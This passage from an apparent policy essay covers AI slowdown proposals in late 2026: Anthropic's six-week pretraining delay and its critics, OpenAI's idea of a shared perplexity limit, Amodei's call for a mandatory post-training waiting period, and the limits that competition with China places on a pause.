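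On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Bostrom expects a pause to help most once a system exists, but protection against theft has to be in place before then, since a thief could copy the model as soon as it was trained.

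*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a company working at twice its old speed would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as before (own arithmetic).

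Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the delay happened, because only the company knew the original date and only the company decides when its security is good enough. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its November share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Tech Trenches therefore believes that Anthropic postponed something, but notes that the company's new products still came out in the autumn.

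The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the wider strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. But Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which encourages its competitors to do the same. thezvi argues that a company could set a good example from second place.

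OpenAI has focused on how to measure speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that in late November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough.

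Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* gives perplexity scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These must be on a modified scale, because perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1. A shared measure would make it easier to tell whether a rival was keeping its word, which might supply some of the trust that the two-rival example requires. But Pachocki did not propose an initial limit. He also conceded that a model can become more capable through better reasoning techniques without its score changing, so companies could stay within the limit and still race.

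On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, UA.News reports. Companies kept releasing new models despite this proposal and Pachocki's. By late November, OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models and Google had released Gemini Neon, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

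Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply. Tech Trenches describes one rule he wants Congress to pass, which would require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Such a law would remove much of the fear that an American competitor would take advantage of a pause.

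An American slowdown wouldn't bind China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company acting alone could therefore gain a few months before losing its lead, and all the American companies acting together could gain perhaps a year. A two-year delay equals about 17 six-week delays (own arithmetic). To delay that long, the United States would have to accept losing its lead, hold China back by other means or persuade China to slow down too.
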